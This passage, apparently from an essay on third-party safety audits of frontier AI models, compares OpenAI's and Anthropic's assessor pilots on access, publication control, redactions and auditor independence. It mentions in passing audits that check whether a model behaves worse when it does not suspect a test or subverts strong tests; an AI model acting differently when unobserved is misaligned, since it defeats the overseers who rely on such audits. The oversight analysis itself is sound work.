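| What terms apply? | access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | no payment; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on further access |
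| What do they publish? | detailed reports at least every quarter | one report, with restrictions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | a senior employee, then the board or similar body, then government if that fails | OpenAI's contact, then executives and a board safety committee |

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". It presents the pilot as a first step, and six weeks is a reasonable length for a pilot. OpenAI need not give reasons for refusing a request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which comes close to what the recommendations call for. The public would therefore learn if OpenAI refused a request to steer a model. The published terms of most earlier audits provided for less disclosure.

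Parity, like the proposed duty to provide steerable endpoints, does little for an auditor at a company that runs no steering tests of its own. An explicit list of operations would be stronger in that case, which is an argument for asking for both parity and a list.

### The complaint about Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers think that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

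OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides may be right about the facts, since the depth of access varies from place to place, and some places give none. Conversations with staff are more useful for running interventions than they might seem. An engineer can tell auditors which layers the company's own probes use, or that a steering test failed last spring because of a bug. Finding that out on their own could take auditors much of a six-week visit.

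### Access without evidence

Access does not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes much of it, saying that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if auditors lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

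In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had more confidential material than they could read but still could not run the experiment that would have tested an explanation. Charnock and colleagues also point out in their paper on access levels that more information is of little value to auditors who have no time to use it. In the AuditBench experiments, agents sometimes received the decisive clue but kept asking about something else.

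Apollo Research proposes organising an audit around specific safety claims, which the developer makes and the auditor tries to verify or falsify. This helps because both sides must ask beforehand what observation would count against a claim. For OpenAI's claim that strong tests do not bring out subversion, for example, the parties would have to agree on how to check whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. An auditor could then ask for write access as part of the test rather than as a favour.

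The weakness of this approach is that the developer chooses the claims. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within a training run partly remedies this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked.

They also propose four assurance levels, which describe how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. They regard the first as the best of current practice and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The scale is a useful corrective to talk of "deep access", because an auditor who can steer a model freely may still be relying on the company's assurance that it is the right model.

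### Who controls the report

An auditor's findings help the public only if the auditor can publish them. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved what non-public information it could disclose. The terms have since improved. Under the November pilots, Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

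The remaining restrictions could still matter a great deal. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded auditor sees. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and individual privacy, and would set a deadline for them. Redaction is a particular problem for causal experiments because readers need the details to judge the results. If a report says that suppressing a representation doubled some kind of misbehaviour, the claim is hard to assess without the layer, the strength of the intervention and the results for the control vectors, and a developer might regard all of these as secrets. Transluce and Apollo Research are at least allowed to say that redactions affected their conclusions.

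Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report would not show if an unreleased model behaved worse than a released one. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of this because it receives Transluce's unredacted findings.

A further limit is that Apollo Research may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that it declined. This rule is less damaging for an auditor with write access, who can treat an engineer's remark as a hypothesis and test it.

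*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is normal practice for a security hole, which an attacker could use until the company closes it. It makes less sense for a finding that a model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. A company can't fix that in a few weeks, so a delay would mainly keep customers from knowing about it.

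### Payment and independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's first condition would exclude auditors that have other significant commercial business with the developer. This is awkward for Anthropic, which announced Accenture as its evaluator on September 18, 2026, the same day the forum published its letter. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture that included a dedicated business group built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore has a stake in Claude's commercial success.

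Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. It also says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. These points are fair, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Even if Faculty does excellent work, a reader could reasonably wonder whether the conflict influenced a favourable report. A second auditor who has no commercial ties and can rerun the key experiments would have the best chance of convincing that reader.

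The independence of OpenAI's assessors is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that helps debug a training run has helped shape the model it is assessing.

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing and equipment costs. This removes the most obvious pressure, but OpenAI still approves the staff, grants or refuses further access, and will decide how much access the 2027 follow-up brings. An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Working for months beside the people being assessed can have the same effect, which is one reason for cooling-off periods before an auditor takes a job with the developer. OpenAI's protocols include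 a section on these periods and on disclosing conflicts.

Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and payment arrangements that keep the auditor from depending on the company under review. They propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. The new body could also require every report to state which operations the auditor could perform on the model. Developers and auditors could start reporting this now, without a new law.
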